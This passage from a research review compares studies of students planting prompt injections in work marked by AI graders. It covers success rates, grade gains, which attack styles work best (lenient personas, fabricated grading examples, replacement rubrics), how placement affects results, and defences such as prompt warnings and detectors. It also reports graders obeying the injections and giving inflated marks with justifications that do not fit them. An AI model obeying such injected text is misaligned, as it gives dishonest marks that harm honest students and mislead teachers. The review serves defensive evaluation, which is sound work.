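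None of the injections raised a mark when GPT-4.1 was the grader. With GPT-4.1 Mini, all six raised the mark on one question, by an average of 1 point out of 10. On average, they did not change the mark on the second question and lowered the mark on the third by 0.83 points out of 8. The paper suggests that some injections drew the model's attention to weaknesses in the answer.

The one-point gain is weak evidence that the injections worked. All six comparisons for that question used the same clean answer, so if GPT-4.1 Mini happened to mark that answer one point too low, all six injections would appear to succeed. This is quite possible, because in the paper's regrading test the model gave only 47.8% of students the same total every time. Grading the clean answer several times would have shown whether its mark was unusually low.

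All 18 injection attempts on GPT-4.1 failed, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 15%, even if the attempts were independent. None of the six injections used a lenient persona, the method that worked best in Sahoo and colleagues' studies. That omission matters because in *How to Trick Your AI TA*, role play succeeded 98% of the time on GPT-4.1 Mini, compared with 4% for a plain order for full marks and 7% for an order to ignore the previous instructions. The notebook test also didn't try the injections without defences, so it can't show whether the defences or the model stopped them.

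The notebook grader has more evidence than a grader given only code, because it also reads the numbers and graphs saved in the file. But it doesn't rerun the code, and a student can edit the saved results before submitting the notebook. The injection test did not cover such edits, which would be fabricated evidence rather than prompt injection. In the course itself, an instructor reviewed every score before releasing it, so any inflation in the test applies to the model's proposed mark, which the instructor could still correct.

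## How far have injections inflated grades for essays and short answers?

In studies of essays and short answers, the average effect of an injection has ranged from a loss of 7.5% of the scale to a gain of 83%. You can't determine what grade an essay deserves by running tests, so these studies mainly compare scores with and without the injection. Their scales range from a right-or-wrong verdict to 27 points, so gains are easier to compare as percentages of the scale.

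### Essays and research papers

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* reports a test on 100 essays by ninth-graders, randomly sampled from a national trial exam in Estonia. GPT-4.1 marked each essay on nine criteria, such as argumentation, vocabulary and punctuation, each worth up to 3 points, for a maximum of 27. The researchers then added a sentence to the end of every essay that ordered the grader to give the maximum, and had GPT-4.1 mark the essays again. The grading prompt contained no warning about instructions in the essay.

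The average mark rose by 6.43 points, or 24% of the scale. All 100 marks rose, by 2 to 16 points. Noise can't explain this, because it would have lowered some of them.

The grading method may explain why every essay gained something. GPT-4.1 marked each of the nine criteria in a separate call, so the injected sentence could work on any of them. It added only 0.71 points per criterion on average, but it had to fail on all nine for an essay to gain nothing.

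Without an injection, GPT-4.1 scored the full set of 781 ninth-grade essays an average of 1.71 points above the human average of 16.08. If the 100 essays were typical of that set, their average without an injection was about 17.8, which is 9.2 points below the maximum. The injection gained about 70% of those points, or 6.4, so the attacked scores would have been about 8.1 points above the human marks. The gap without an injection was larger for 764 twelfth-grade essays, which GPT-4.1 scored 4.68 points above the human average. That is nearly three-quarters of the injection's estimated effect on the ninth-grade essays.

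Newer models barely responded to similar orders in Wanjura and colleagues' study of 144 papers. Half were university students' papers in English, biology, psychology and political science, and half were much longer professional papers from SSRN, an online research archive. The rubric had five criteria worth up to 2 points each. The researchers designed it to keep scores without an injection near the middle of the scale, so that marks had room to rise. All the injections ordered the grader to give full marks.

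Injections raised grades by an average of 2.6 percentage points across Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, or about a quarter of a point out of 10. With roughly 40,000 gradings, this effect is statistically significant, but it would rarely matter to a student. Claude's grades barely changed under almost any condition. GPT-5.2's rose slightly under some conditions, both with its reasoning off and with it set to low.

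The average is a poor guide to Gemini 3 Pro, because some injections raised its marks on the longer papers by more than 10 percentage points. Those papers were professional research, so this result may apply more to dissertations and peer review than to ordinary essays. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, was much more vulnerable than any of the three. Its marks rose by an average of nearly 20 percentage points, or 2 points out of 10.

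Wanjura and colleagues tested only simple orders in plain text, and they caution that more sophisticated attacks could have larger effects. Their study shows that some models are good at ignoring a direct order, but not how those models would respond to a false persona or fabricated grading examples.

### Three kinds of injection on five graders

In *Important** You should give me full credits!*, Li and colleagues compared three kinds of injection. The first was five short texts written by hand, including a direct order, a replacement rubric and a lenient persona. The second was an injection that another language model refined, using marks from Gemini 3 Flash as feedback. The third was a set of fabricated grading examples.

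They tested these on 100 real answers to each of 30 questions, most of them marked out of 3 or 4. The questions covered artificial intelligence, chemistry and earth science, and the tests also included a set of school essays of 150 to 550 words. Each model graded each answer five times. The table shows the success rate, which counts any gain as a success, followed by the average gain as a percentage of the scale, both averaged over the four subject areas.

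| Grader | Written by hand | Refined by a model | Fabricated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100%, +61% | 62%, +20% | 81%, +36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88%, +43% | 49%, +15% | 60%, +24% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60%, +21% | 44%, +14% | 85%, +43% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 77%, +23% | 28%, +2% | 65%, +10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5%, −2% | 2%, −4% | 47%, +14% |
| **Average** | **66%, +29%** | **37%, +9%** | **68%, +25%** |

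Across all combinations of grader, injection and subject, the average success rate was 56.9% and the average gain was about 21% of the scale. By grader, the average gain ranged from 3% for Claude to 39% for Llama.

Fabricated examples succeeded slightly more often than the other two kinds of attack, and Li and colleagues conclude that they were the strongest. But hand-written injections added more marks, and fabricated examples had the highest success rate only because Claude largely resisted the other two kinds. Without Claude, hand-written injections had a success rate of 81% and an average gain of 37%, compared with 73% and 28% for fabricated examples.

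The injection that a model had refined using feedback from Gemini 3 Flash did worst overall, even against that grader. Li and colleagues suggest that the attacking model can't tell from a mark alone why an attempt failed. In ordinary jailbreaking, the attacker can read the target's reply and adjust the next attempt.

In the same study, proprietary models were generally more resistant than models with downloadable weights. But Gemini 3 Flash, which is proprietary, had an average gain of 28%, slightly more than the 26% for Qwen3-4B, a small downloadable model. Much of the difference between the two groups comes from Claude.

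With GPT-5 Mini, fabricated examples succeeded on 92% of the essays, but the average gain was only 13% of the scale. The essays were worth 3 marks, so one mark is 33% of the scale. If every success had added at least one mark, the average gain would have been at least 23%, even if all the other essays had dropped from 3 to 0. Many successes must therefore have added less than one mark. Li and colleagues probably averaged the five gradings before comparing them, in which case a rise of a fifth of a mark counted as a success.

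Some of the results for fabricated examples may also come from few answers. On the earth science questions, these examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's marks by an average of 33% of the scale, but the p-value was 0.175. No answer can gain or lose more than 100% of the scale, so a 33% average gain over 100 answers would always be highly significant. Unless one of the figures is a misprint, this result comes from fewer than 20 answers. The essay results appear to cover only one writing task. The two science sets contain eight of the 30 questions and the artificial intelligence set contains more than 20, so only one can be an essay question.

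### Larger gains on one exam than another

*SteadyEval* (Anghel, Craciun and colleagues, 2026) used 428 real answers from two university exams, in machine learning and computer networking. Two people had marked each answer from 1 to 10. The AI grader was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small downloadable model, run at temperature zero. It graded each answer once without an injection and once with each of four injections. An injection counted as successful if it raised the grade by at least 2 points.

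| Injection | Average gain (points) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement rubric | 2.15 | 53.9% |
| Order hidden in a comment | 1.31 | 44.2% |
| Direct order | 1.15 | 41.5% |
| Role play | 0.34 | 33.2% |

The average gain was 1.23 points, or 14% of the scale. Role play had the smallest effect, although it was by far the most effective injection in Sahoo and colleagues' studies of code. Each type of injection had only one wording, so the ranking may not hold for other wordings.

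The injections added 1.95 points on the networking exam but only 0.57 on the machine learning exam. Both exams used the same grader, scale and injected text, so the difference must come from the questions, rubrics or answers. The average increase in one course may therefore be a poor predictor of the increase in another.

The injections brought the model's marks closer to the human marks, reducing the average difference from 2.67 points to 2.14. Anghel and colleagues explain that the human marks were relatively high, so inflated marks could end up closer to them by accident. In this case the injections made the grading more accurate on average, but they were still unfair, because honest students would have kept their less accurate marks.

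### Right-or-wrong verdicts

In *GradingAttack*, Li and colleagues tested two main attacks on seven downloadable models that marked answers as right or wrong. One was a role-play instruction to pretend that the answer was right or wrong, whichever the attacker chose. The other was a string of 20 tokens, which a program revised up to 500 times to make the attacker's chosen verdict more likely. The table shows the average success rates across the seven models.

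| Answers | Role play | Optimised string |
|---|---|---|
| Maths from the Chinese college entrance exam | 44.1% | 16.3% |
| High-school competition maths | 48.7% | 16.2% |
| Primary-school maths in English | 43.3% | 20.2% |
| Primary-school maths in Chinese | 49.0% | 27.5% |
| School science | 38.4% | 15.3% |

To optimise a string this way, the attacker needs access to the model's internal calculations and the full grading prompt. A student would rarely have both, so the results for role play are more relevant to ordinary coursework.

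The role-play averages combine models with very different results. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave the attacker's verdict at least 98% of the time on every set of answers. Qwen2.5-7B, which lacks the extra training to follow instructions, did so between 0.3% and 8% of the time. That low rate doesn't necessarily make it a safe grader, because under the study's definition an attack also fails when the model gives no clear verdict.

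Only the school science set contains answers by real students. For the four maths sets, Li and colleagues had 42 language models solve the problems and treated each model as a student. A model's wrong solution may be quite unlike a child's, for example fluent and complete except for one faulty step, which could make a grader more willing to accept it. Role play had its lowest average success rate, 38%, on the real students' answers, and that average drops to 28% without Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. But the lower rate could also be due to the subject, since those were the only science answers.

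### Requests for a particular mark

Most of these injections are instructions to give full marks or a favourable verdict. Milani and colleagues instead tested instructions to give either at least a pass or a mark in the top quarter of the scale. They used 32 real exam answers from an e-business course at Hong Kong Baptist University, all to the same question, which required an analysis of a chain of wellness centres. The scale ran from 0 to 12, with a pass at 4 and the top quarter starting at 9. The graders were the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Perplexity and Copilot as of August 2025.

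When each chatbot graded one answer per session, every injection produced the pass or top mark it requested. Depending on the chatbot, requests for a pass added an average of 1.4 to 2.3 points, and requests for a top mark added 3.8 to 5.6 points, or 32% to 47% of the scale.

These gains depend heavily on the clean score and the mark requested in the injection. In the Copilot examples that Milani and colleagues publish, an answer with a clean score of 3 rose to 4 when the requested mark was a pass and to 9 when it was a top mark. Two other answers rose from 5 and 6 to 9. Each time, the grader gave the lowest mark that satisfied the request, so the gain was the difference between that mark and the clean score. A chatbot with a larger average gain may therefore have started from lower clean scores rather than followed the injection more closely than the others.

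Some of the written justifications didn't match the new marks. DeepSeek gave a failing answer a 9 while calling its analysis "critically underdeveloped". Copilot's comments usually fitted the higher marks better, so a teacher reading them would have had less reason to doubt the grade.

The effects were smaller when a chatbot graded the whole class in one session, although Milani and colleagues conclude that grading a class together amplifies the bias. Requests for a top mark added only 0.4 to 2.0 points, and between 9% and 63% succeeded. One reason may be that the chatbots graded a group more generously even without an injection, which left marks less room to rise. Four of the six gave the group no failing marks, which made it impossible to test a request for a pass. The study has no human marks for comparison, so it can't show whether the failing marks or the more generous ones were closer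 to what the answers deserved.

The 100% success rates come from a small sample. The study included about 500 gradings, divided among six chatbots and two ways of grading, and many had no injection, so each chatbot's rate is based on a few dozen attacks at most. Even 30 successes in 30 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of 88%. Milani and colleagues had also adjusted the injections after some chatbots followed them only weakly in preliminary tests. A student who couldn't test an injection first might have less success.

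### Length and position

Wanjura and colleagues compared two injections, a one-sentence order and a long paragraph. The paragraph had more than twice the effect on the three frontier models, although both effects were small. On GPT-4o mini, it had up to six times the effect. The paragraph also contained a claim of authority over all earlier instructions and a demand for full marks on every criterion, so its content may have mattered more than its length.

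The most effective position for the injection differed between models. Gemini 3 Pro responded to the long paragraph at the beginning or in the middle of the longer papers, but hardly at all at the end, so a study that tested only the end of each paper would have missed nearly all of its vulnerability. GPT-4o mini responded most strongly when the paragraph came at the end. Position made little difference for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

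In *GradingAttack*, the success rate also depended on the injection's position. On the college entrance exam, role play succeeded 49.3% of the time when placed at the end of the whole grading prompt, 29.5% at the end of the student's answer, and 14.8% at the beginning of the answer. The main result for Llama 3.1 8B on the same exam is also 49.3%, so the main results appear to come from injections at the end of the whole prompt.

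A student controls only the answer, so an injection can come last in the prompt only if the teacher's software puts the answer last. The lower rate for injections at the end of the answer implies that the software in this study didn't do so. For a student attacking Llama 3.1 8B, 29.5% is therefore the more realistic figure. The other six models may also have been less vulnerable to injections inside the answer, but the comparison of positions doesn't show by how much.

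*SteadyEval* describes the injected text in one place as part of the student's answer and in another as the final part of the prompt, after the marking criteria. For three of the four injections, markers in the prompt labelled the text as an attack by the student. A real student would not add such a label, so these injections might have worked better without it.

An injection can work even when other text follows it in the prompt. In *Important** You should give me full credits!*, Li and colleagues always put the student's answer before the reference answer and the rubric, in the middle of the prompt, and more than half of the attacks still raised the mark. Wording may matter more than position. When *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* tested both with Gemini 3 Flash on conference papers, position had a clear effect, but wording had the largest, and the strongest wording almost completely determined the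 score.

### Injections that lower marks

Claude Sonnet 4.6's largest average loss was 7.5% of the scale, from the model-refined injection on the 3-mark chemistry questions. That is a little over a fifth of a mark per answer.

Fabricated examples had the opposite effect on Claude, raising the average mark it gave in every subject area by 3% to 24% of the scale, although the smallest gain was not statistically significant. This may be because fabricated examples contain no explicit order, so Claude is less likely to treat them as an attempt to cheat.

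Claude may have penalised students for attempting an injection, or the injected text may have lowered their grades by cluttering their answers. Li and colleagues had no placebo control, so they can't separate the two effects.

Mistral's scores in *SteadyEval* rose on average but fell for many answers. On the machine learning exam, at least a quarter of the attacked scores were 2 or more points below the clean score. For a typical answer from either exam, the highest and lowest of its five scores were 4 points apart. With role play, about a third of the answers gained at least 2 points, but the average gain was only 0.34, so the remaining answers must have lost about half a point or more on average.

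These swings are so large and inconsistent that we can't assume every rise means the model obeyed the injection. Mistral may be sensitive to any added text, in which case part of the 1.23-point average gain may not have come from the instruction.

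## Why do studies disagree about how vulnerable AI graders are?

Wanjura and colleagues found that injections raised the grades given by three leading model families by an average of only 2.6 percentage points. Two months earlier, in *The Compliance Paradox*, Sahoo and colleagues had reported that role play succeeded more than 90% of the time on three of their nine models. The first figure is an average gain and the second is a success rate, but the results differ widely even on a common scale, mainly because the researchers tried different injections on different models.

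### The main results on one scale

The table shows average gains as a percentage of the score range. Each study defines success by its own rule, given in brackets, so the success rates can't be ranked against each other. A dash means the study doesn't report a figure.

| Study and attack | Graders | Answers | Baseline | Average gain | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How to Trick Your AI TA*, role play | Six small or older models | Incorrect programs | True score | 51% | 88% (over 15 marks) |
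| Same study, all 17 attacks | Same | Same | True score | 3% | 31% (over 15 marks) |
| *The Compliance Paradox*, role play | Nine models | Student programs | Clean score | At most 30% | 74% (over 15 marks) |
| Same study, all attacks | Eight models, without GPT-5 | Same | Clean score | At most 7% | 37% (over 15 marks) |
| Li and colleagues, written by hand | Five models | Real answers to 30 questions | Clean score | 29% | 66% (any gain) |
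| Same study, fabricated examples | Same | Same | Clean score | 25% | 68% (any gain) |
| Wanjura and colleagues, orders for full marks | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro | 144 student and research papers | Clean score | 2.6% | – |
| Same study and orders | GPT-4o mini | Same | Clean score | Nearly 20% | – |
| *Machine-Assisted Grading*, one order | GPT-4.1 | 100 school essays | Clean score | 24% | 100% (any gain) |
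| *SteadyEval*, four injections | Mistral 7B | 428 exam answers | Clean score | 14% | 43% (2 points or more) |
| Milani and colleagues, request for a top mark | Six chatbots | 32 exam answers | Clean score | 32–47% | 100% (requested mark given) |
| *GradingAttack*, role play | Seven downloadable models | Maths and science answers | None | Cannot be converted | 38–49% (chosen verdict) |

The upper limits for *The Compliance Paradox* come from its severity index. The results of *GradingAttack* can't be converted into marks gained, because its graders only judge answers right or wrong.

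### The strongest attack or the average attack

*How to Trick Your AI TA* reports a very large result for role play and a very small average over all 17 attacks. This average is close to Wanjura and colleagues' 2.6 points, but that is partly a coincidence because the average includes the graders' leniency.

An average over attacks also depends on how many weak ones the researchers include. If Sahoo and colleagues had added ten useless attacks to their 17, the average would have fallen by more than a third, although the graders would have been no safer.

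In *How to Trick Your AI TA*, the two attacks most like Wanjura and colleagues' orders to give full marks produced grades 0.6 points above and 3.4 points below the true score. So the two studies disagree about this kind of injection much less than their best-known figures suggest. Such orders can still work on some models, as they did on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini.

No study in the table tested role play on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro. The nearest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, whose hand-written injections included a lenient persona. Those injections failed almost completely on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but raised grades by 43% of the scale on Gemini 3 Flash. Wanjura and colleagues' small average is therefore weak evidence about how Gemini 3 Pro would respond to a persona.

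Studies also differ in what they assume the attacker knows. In *Important** You should give me full credits!*, Li and colleagues criticise *GradingAttack* for assuming the attacker can tailor the injection to each question, which students in an exam can rarely do. But this extra knowledge doesn't explain the high figures in the table, since Li and colleagues' hand-written injections worked well without it.

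### Failing work and success thresholds

Weak work has more room to gain marks, which explains some of the difference between the studies, but not most of it. In *How to Trick Your AI TA*, the incorrect programs could gain at least 65 points on average, and role play achieved at most 78% of the possible gain. Wanjura and colleagues' rubric kept scores near the middle of the scale, so they could still rise by about 50 points. If an injection had achieved 78% of that, the average rise would have been 39 points, 15 times the actual rise.

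The success threshold matters most when a reader infers the size of the gains from a success rate. On Llama 3.1 8B, role play raised 97% of marks by more than 15 points. The average gain must therefore have been at least 12 points, even if every other mark fell from 100 to zero. Under the any-gain rule, a 97% success rate could mean an average gain of less than one point.

### The same model in different studies

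Wanjura and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that vulnerability depends on the model. They gave every grader the same papers, rubric and injections, and GPT-4o mini's marks rose nearly eight times as much as those of the three newer model families.

A few models appear in more than one study, so we can look for causes other than the choice of model. Llama 3.1 8B was very vulnerable in both *The Compliance Paradox* and Li and colleagues' study, despite the different subjects and success rules. GPT-5 Mini's results are much harder to reconcile. Role play raised its marks for code by an average of at most 0.6 points out of 100, but Li and colleagues' hand-written injections raised its marks for written answers by an average of 23% of the scale. Different success thresholds can't explain this gap, because average gains don't depend on a threshold. The two studies also differ in subject,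 injection wording and grading prompt, and any of these could be the cause.

Results also differed for GPT-4.1. An injected order raised the marks it gave to all 100 school essays, where the prompt had no defences, but no injection raised its marks for the notebooks in *Beyond Unit Tests*, where the grader had some defences.

Because the essays and notebooks also differ in other ways, a controlled comparison is more convincing. Li and colleagues repeated their attacks after adding instructions to the grading prompt that told the model to resist them. The average gain from hand-written injections fell from 29% of the scale to 20%, but the gain fell from 21% to 4% on Qwen3-4B and only from 61% to 55% on Llama 3.1 8B. Two researchers who tested Qwen3-4B with the same injections could therefore reach opposite conclusions because only one of them had told the model to resist. The added instructions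 made little difference against fabricated grading examples, for which the average gain fell from 25% to 23%.

### Marking answers or comparing them

In every study in the table, the model judges each answer separately. A model can instead rank answers by comparing them in pairs and choosing the better one each time. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2024) tested both methods on machine-written summaries and replies in conversations.

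Raina and colleagues attacked FlanT5-xl, a model with 3 billion parameters. A program tried English words one at a time, kept the word that raised the model's judgement most, and repeated the search until it had a four-word phrase. The same phrase had to work on every text. For comparisons, the model judged each pair in both orders, and they averaged the two results so that neither text benefited from coming first.

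| Text and quality judged | Mark from 1 to 5, before and after | Chance of winning a comparison, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall | 3.73 → 4.74 | 50% → 51% |
| Summaries, consistency | 3.88 → 4.35 | 50% → 57% |
| Replies, overall | 2.93 → 4.63 | 50% → 54% |
| Replies, continuity | 3.02 → 4.32 | 50% → 54% |

The marks rose by 12% to 43% of the scale. These gains can't be compared directly with a chance of winning, so Raina and colleagues also calculated where each altered text ranked among its unaltered rivals. Four words were enough to put nearly every text first when the grader marked texts separately, but the texts moved up only slightly when it compared them. Raina and colleagues suggest that comparisons are harder to manipulate because a phrase has to work regardless of what the other text contains.

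This explanation is less convincing for the injections in later studies. The four-word phrases contained no instruction, but a student can write an instruction that tells the model which answer to choose, and its meaning doesn't depend on the rival answer. Raina and colleagues also tested larger models (Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5) only with the phrases for separate marks, so their evidence that comparisons are harder to manipulate comes from one small, old model.

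Comparing every pair in a class of 100 in both orders also takes 9,900 judgements instead of 100. The result is a ranking, so the teacher still has to decide which ranks pass.

### Are more capable models more vulnerable?

In *The Compliance Paradox*, Sahoo and colleagues argue that the better a model follows instructions, the worse it is at objective grading. They propose that training a model to be helpful also teaches it to obey instructions injected by students. But their results don't show that larger models are more vulnerable. This table averages the figures for the six downloadable models, grouped into large and small as in the paper.

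| Models | Role play: success | Role play: severity | All attacks: success | All attacks: severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B, GPT-OSS 120B) | 72% | 28 | 28% | 3 |
| Small (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B) | 89% | 39 | 41% | 8 |

The small models did worse on all four measures. The rank correlation between model size and attack success rate is 0.09 for role play and −0.6 for all attacks. With only six models, a correlation would have to be about 0.89 in magnitude to be statistically significant, so the data don't establish that vulnerability either rises or falls with model size.

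Size is an imperfect measure of capability, but the paper doesn't use a better one. Its results table lists Llama 3.1 8B as a small model, while an appendix groups it with DeepSeek as one of the most capable. Sahoo and colleagues' explanations for the exceptions would also fit almost any result, because they blame obedience when a large model fails and limited capacity when a small one does. They attribute GPT-5 Mini's resistance to an inability to understand the injections. That is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' results, in which GPT-5 Mini raised its marks in response to 77% of hand-written injections.

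GPT-5 provides some support for the claim, since role play succeeded 72% of the time on GPT-5 and only 30% on GPT-5 Mini. But GPT-5's figures for role play and for the average attack are identical in every language, while on the other eight models role play succeeded 4 to 68 percentage points more often than the average attack. Sahoo and colleagues probably ran only role play on GPT-5. The table could also be wrong, since the paper describes 17 attacks on nine models and never mentions an exception. Either way, only GPT-5's role-play result is usable.

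*How to Trick Your AI TA* provides better evidence for the claim. In its tests, presenting the request for marks as part of a research study worked well only on the two proprietary models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 Mini, perhaps because a complicated pretext works only on a model that can follow it.

In other studies, the most vulnerable graders were usually small models, such as GPT-4o mini in Wanjura and colleagues' study and Llama 3.1 8B in Li and colleagues'. But Gemini 3 Flash did slightly worse than the much smaller Qwen3-4B. Developers also train some models to resist injections, and newer, more capable models are more likely to have had that training. To separate the effect of size from that of training, researchers would need to test several sizes of the same model with the same training.

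### How resistant are the models of late 2026?

The newest models resist injections much better than most of the graders in these studies, at least in tests of AI agents, which browse the web, write code or handle documents. Many of the figures come from Gray Swan, a security company that also ran a public injection competition. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the competition in a paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes.

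The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports results from Anthropic's July 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 5. In a Gray Swan test that allowed attackers 15 attempts, they succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.6% against Claude Mythos 5, 2.8% against Fable 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. In a separate test of web browsing, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios.

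Results on LivePI, another test of injections in outside content, are less reassuring. Success rates in May 2026 ranged from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* (2026). Success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards.

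OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rarely followed injections placed directly in a chat but followed more of those that came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). AI grading doesn't clearly fit either category. A teacher may paste the student's answer into the same message as the rubric or attach it as a file, and the model's resistance could differ between the two.

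A model that barely responds to a simple order in an essay can still be vulnerable to a skilled attacker. Two of Wanjura and colleagues' graders also appear in an earlier Gray Swan test, which used much stronger attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Success rates against rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were as high as 92%.

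A student usually submits work only once, so the single-attempt rate is the most relevant of these. But a teacher grades many students, and if 50 of them each tried a different injection with a 4.7% chance of success, two or three would succeed on average.

None of these tests measures marks, so they can't show how much a successful injection would inflate a grade. They may also miss injections that don't look like attacks, such as the fabricated grading examples that often raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's marks. A low rate for the latest model is also weak evidence that a grading service running an older or cheaper model is safe. Even the July figures are a little out of date, since Anthropic released newer models in November (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)).

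### What a study needs to report

The most useful thing researchers can publish is a file with the true, clean and attacked scores for every answer. Readers could then calculate any of the success rates, average gains and severity measures for themselves. To make the results comparable with other studies, researchers also need to report at least the following:

- The exact model version, its settings and the date of the test.
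- The full grading prompt, including any warning about injections and the position of the student's answer.
- Where the answers came from and how the researchers chose them.
- The results of every attack they tried, including the failures, and whether they refined the wording on the same grader.
- The average gain over the clean score as a percentage of the score range, with a confidence interval.
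- The success rule, and how often regrading the work without an injection satisfies it.
- The number of answers behind each figure, and how many times the model graded each one.
- The result of at least one injection copied unchanged from an earlier study. Without one, a difference between two studies could always be due to the wording.

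## How do detection and defences change the measured harm?

An inflated mark does lasting harm only if it stays on the student's record. Most studies so far measure only the attacked score, which a detector, a teacher or a second marker may correct before it is recorded. If F is the mark on the record and C is the clean score, the lasting effect of an injection is the average of F − C over all attacked answers. For example, if an injection adds 40 marks to every answer and a teacher restores the clean score for three in four of them, the lasting effect is 10 marks.

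Defences can also change honest students' marks or cast suspicion on them, so a study of a defence has to measure its effect on these students as well as on those who inject prompts.

### Graders rarely mention an injection

The three frontier model families in Wanjura and colleagues' study mentioned an injection in 1.4% of trials. GPT-5.2 with reasoning off and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 2.6% to 2.8% of trials, Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.1%, and GPT-4o mini never. Claude largely resisted the injections while GPT-4o mini was highly vulnerable, so a teacher can't assume a mark is sound just because the grader mentions no injection.

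When a model resists an injection without mentioning it, the mark is unaffected, but the student faces no penalty and can try again on the next assignment. Wanjura and colleagues advise having a second model review the transcripts of important gradings, but they did not measure how many injections such a review would find.

A grader's explanation can give more evidence of an attack when the attack works. In *Important** You should give me full credits!*, Li and colleagues asked the graders to reason step by step. After successful attacks, the reasoning often included a remark that the grader was following an updated instruction. Software can search for such remarks, but only if the grader writes an explanation, and the graders in *How to Trick Your AI TA* returned only numbers.

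### The camouflage attack score

The camouflage attack score in *GradingAttack* multiplies the square root of the success rate by a U-shaped weight for stealth. With Li and colleagues' settings, the weight depends as follows on how much of its accuracy the grader keeps:

| Share of accuracy that remains | Weight |
|---|---|
| 99% or more | 3.20 |
| 90% | 1.06 |
| 50% | 0.64 |
| 10% | 1.06 |
| 1% | 3.20 |

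An attack that leaves the grader with a tenth of its accuracy therefore counts as better camouflaged than one that leaves it with half.

Two results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the college entrance exam show that the score is hard to interpret. An optimised string succeeded 3.5% of the time and scored 0.60, while role play succeeded 98.9% of the time and scored 0.70. The string's score implies that it left accuracy practically unchanged, but role play's score is consistent with the grader keeping either 29% or 71% of its accuracy.

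An attack that changes no verdicts can still get a high score. Suppose a weak grader already marks half of the wrong answers right, and the added text has no effect. Under the paper's definition, the success rate is 50%, because half of the responses contain the verdict the attacker wanted. Accuracy is unchanged, so the weight is at its maximum of 3.20 and the score is √0.5 × 3.20 = 2.26. The paper's highest score is 2.38, for role play on Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had a success rate of 55% and also had the maximum weight. That attack may have flipped equal numbers of correct and incorrect verdicts, or it may have changed very few.

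Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of what a teacher sees. If one student in a class of 100 uses an injection, the grader's accuracy changes by at most one percentage point, however wrong that student's mark is. A more direct test would be to show teachers marks and comments, some from submissions containing injections, and count how many of those they question.

### Warnings and detectors

In *Important** You should give me full credits!*, Li and colleagues tested two defences that need no changes to the grading model. The first was a warning in the grading prompt, which they tried in four versions. One put markers around the student's answer and told the model to treat everything between them as untrusted. Another listed common kinds of manipulation and told the model to ignore them. A third, at the end of the prompt, restated that only the official rubric counted. The fourth combined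 the other three.

The second defence was a separate detector that checks each answer for injections before it reaches the grader. The best detector was PIGuard, a small classifier from Li, Liu and colleagues (2025).

Each cell in this table gives the success rate, which counts any gain as a success, and the average gain as a percentage of the scale. Both are averaged over the five graders.

| Injection | No defence | Warning in the prompt | PIGuard |
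|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 66%, +29% | 46%, +20% | 8%, +2% |
| Refined by a model | 37%, +9% | 22%, +1% | 8%, +2% |
| Fabricated examples | 68%, +25% | 65%, +23% | 18%, +6% |

With warnings, injections succeeded an average of 16% of the time across the three kinds on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but between 44% and 63% on the other four graders. On GPT-5 Mini, the refined injection succeeded more often with a warning (41%) than without one (28%). The gains were small with and without the warning, so noise may explain the difference.

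A warning's position may affect how well it works. Li and colleagues measured Qwen3-4B's attention to each sentence, which is the weight the model gives that sentence as it writes its reply. The markers, which came with an instruction before the student's answer, cut attention to the injected text by 54.5%. The two warnings after the answer cut it by about 28% and 32%. These results come from one model, and attention is only an indirect sign of what determines the mark.

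PIGuard did much better, but the comparison overstates its advantage in two ways. When PIGuard flagged an answer, Li and colleagues gave that answer its clean score, which assumes that someone can remove the injection perfectly. Using the clean score also prevents flagged answers from gaining a fraction of a mark by chance. Answers graded with a warning can still gain marks this way, and the any-gain rule counts each such gain as a successful attack.

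PIGuard caught 94% of the hand-written injections, 88% of the refined ones and 78% of the fabricated examples. It missed about half of the fabricated examples in earth science answers and a quarter of those in essays, but fewer than a tenth in chemistry and artificial intelligence answers. Overall, 22% of the fabricated examples escaped detection and 18% succeeded in raising the mark, so most of those it missed worked.

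Another detector, OSS-Guard, caught 96% of hand-written injections, about as many as PIGuard, but only 7% of the refined ones and 3% of the fabricated examples. A school that tested it only on hand-written injections would overestimate how well it detects the other attacks, so reports of detection rates need to specify the attack.

### Honest students and false alarms

The warnings hardly changed honest students' marks. Li and colleagues graded untouched answers with and without each warning and averaged the absolute differences, so rises and falls could not cancel out. The largest average difference was under 1%. If that is a percentage of the full scale, fewer than three in 100 honest answers to a 3-mark question could have changed by a whole mark.

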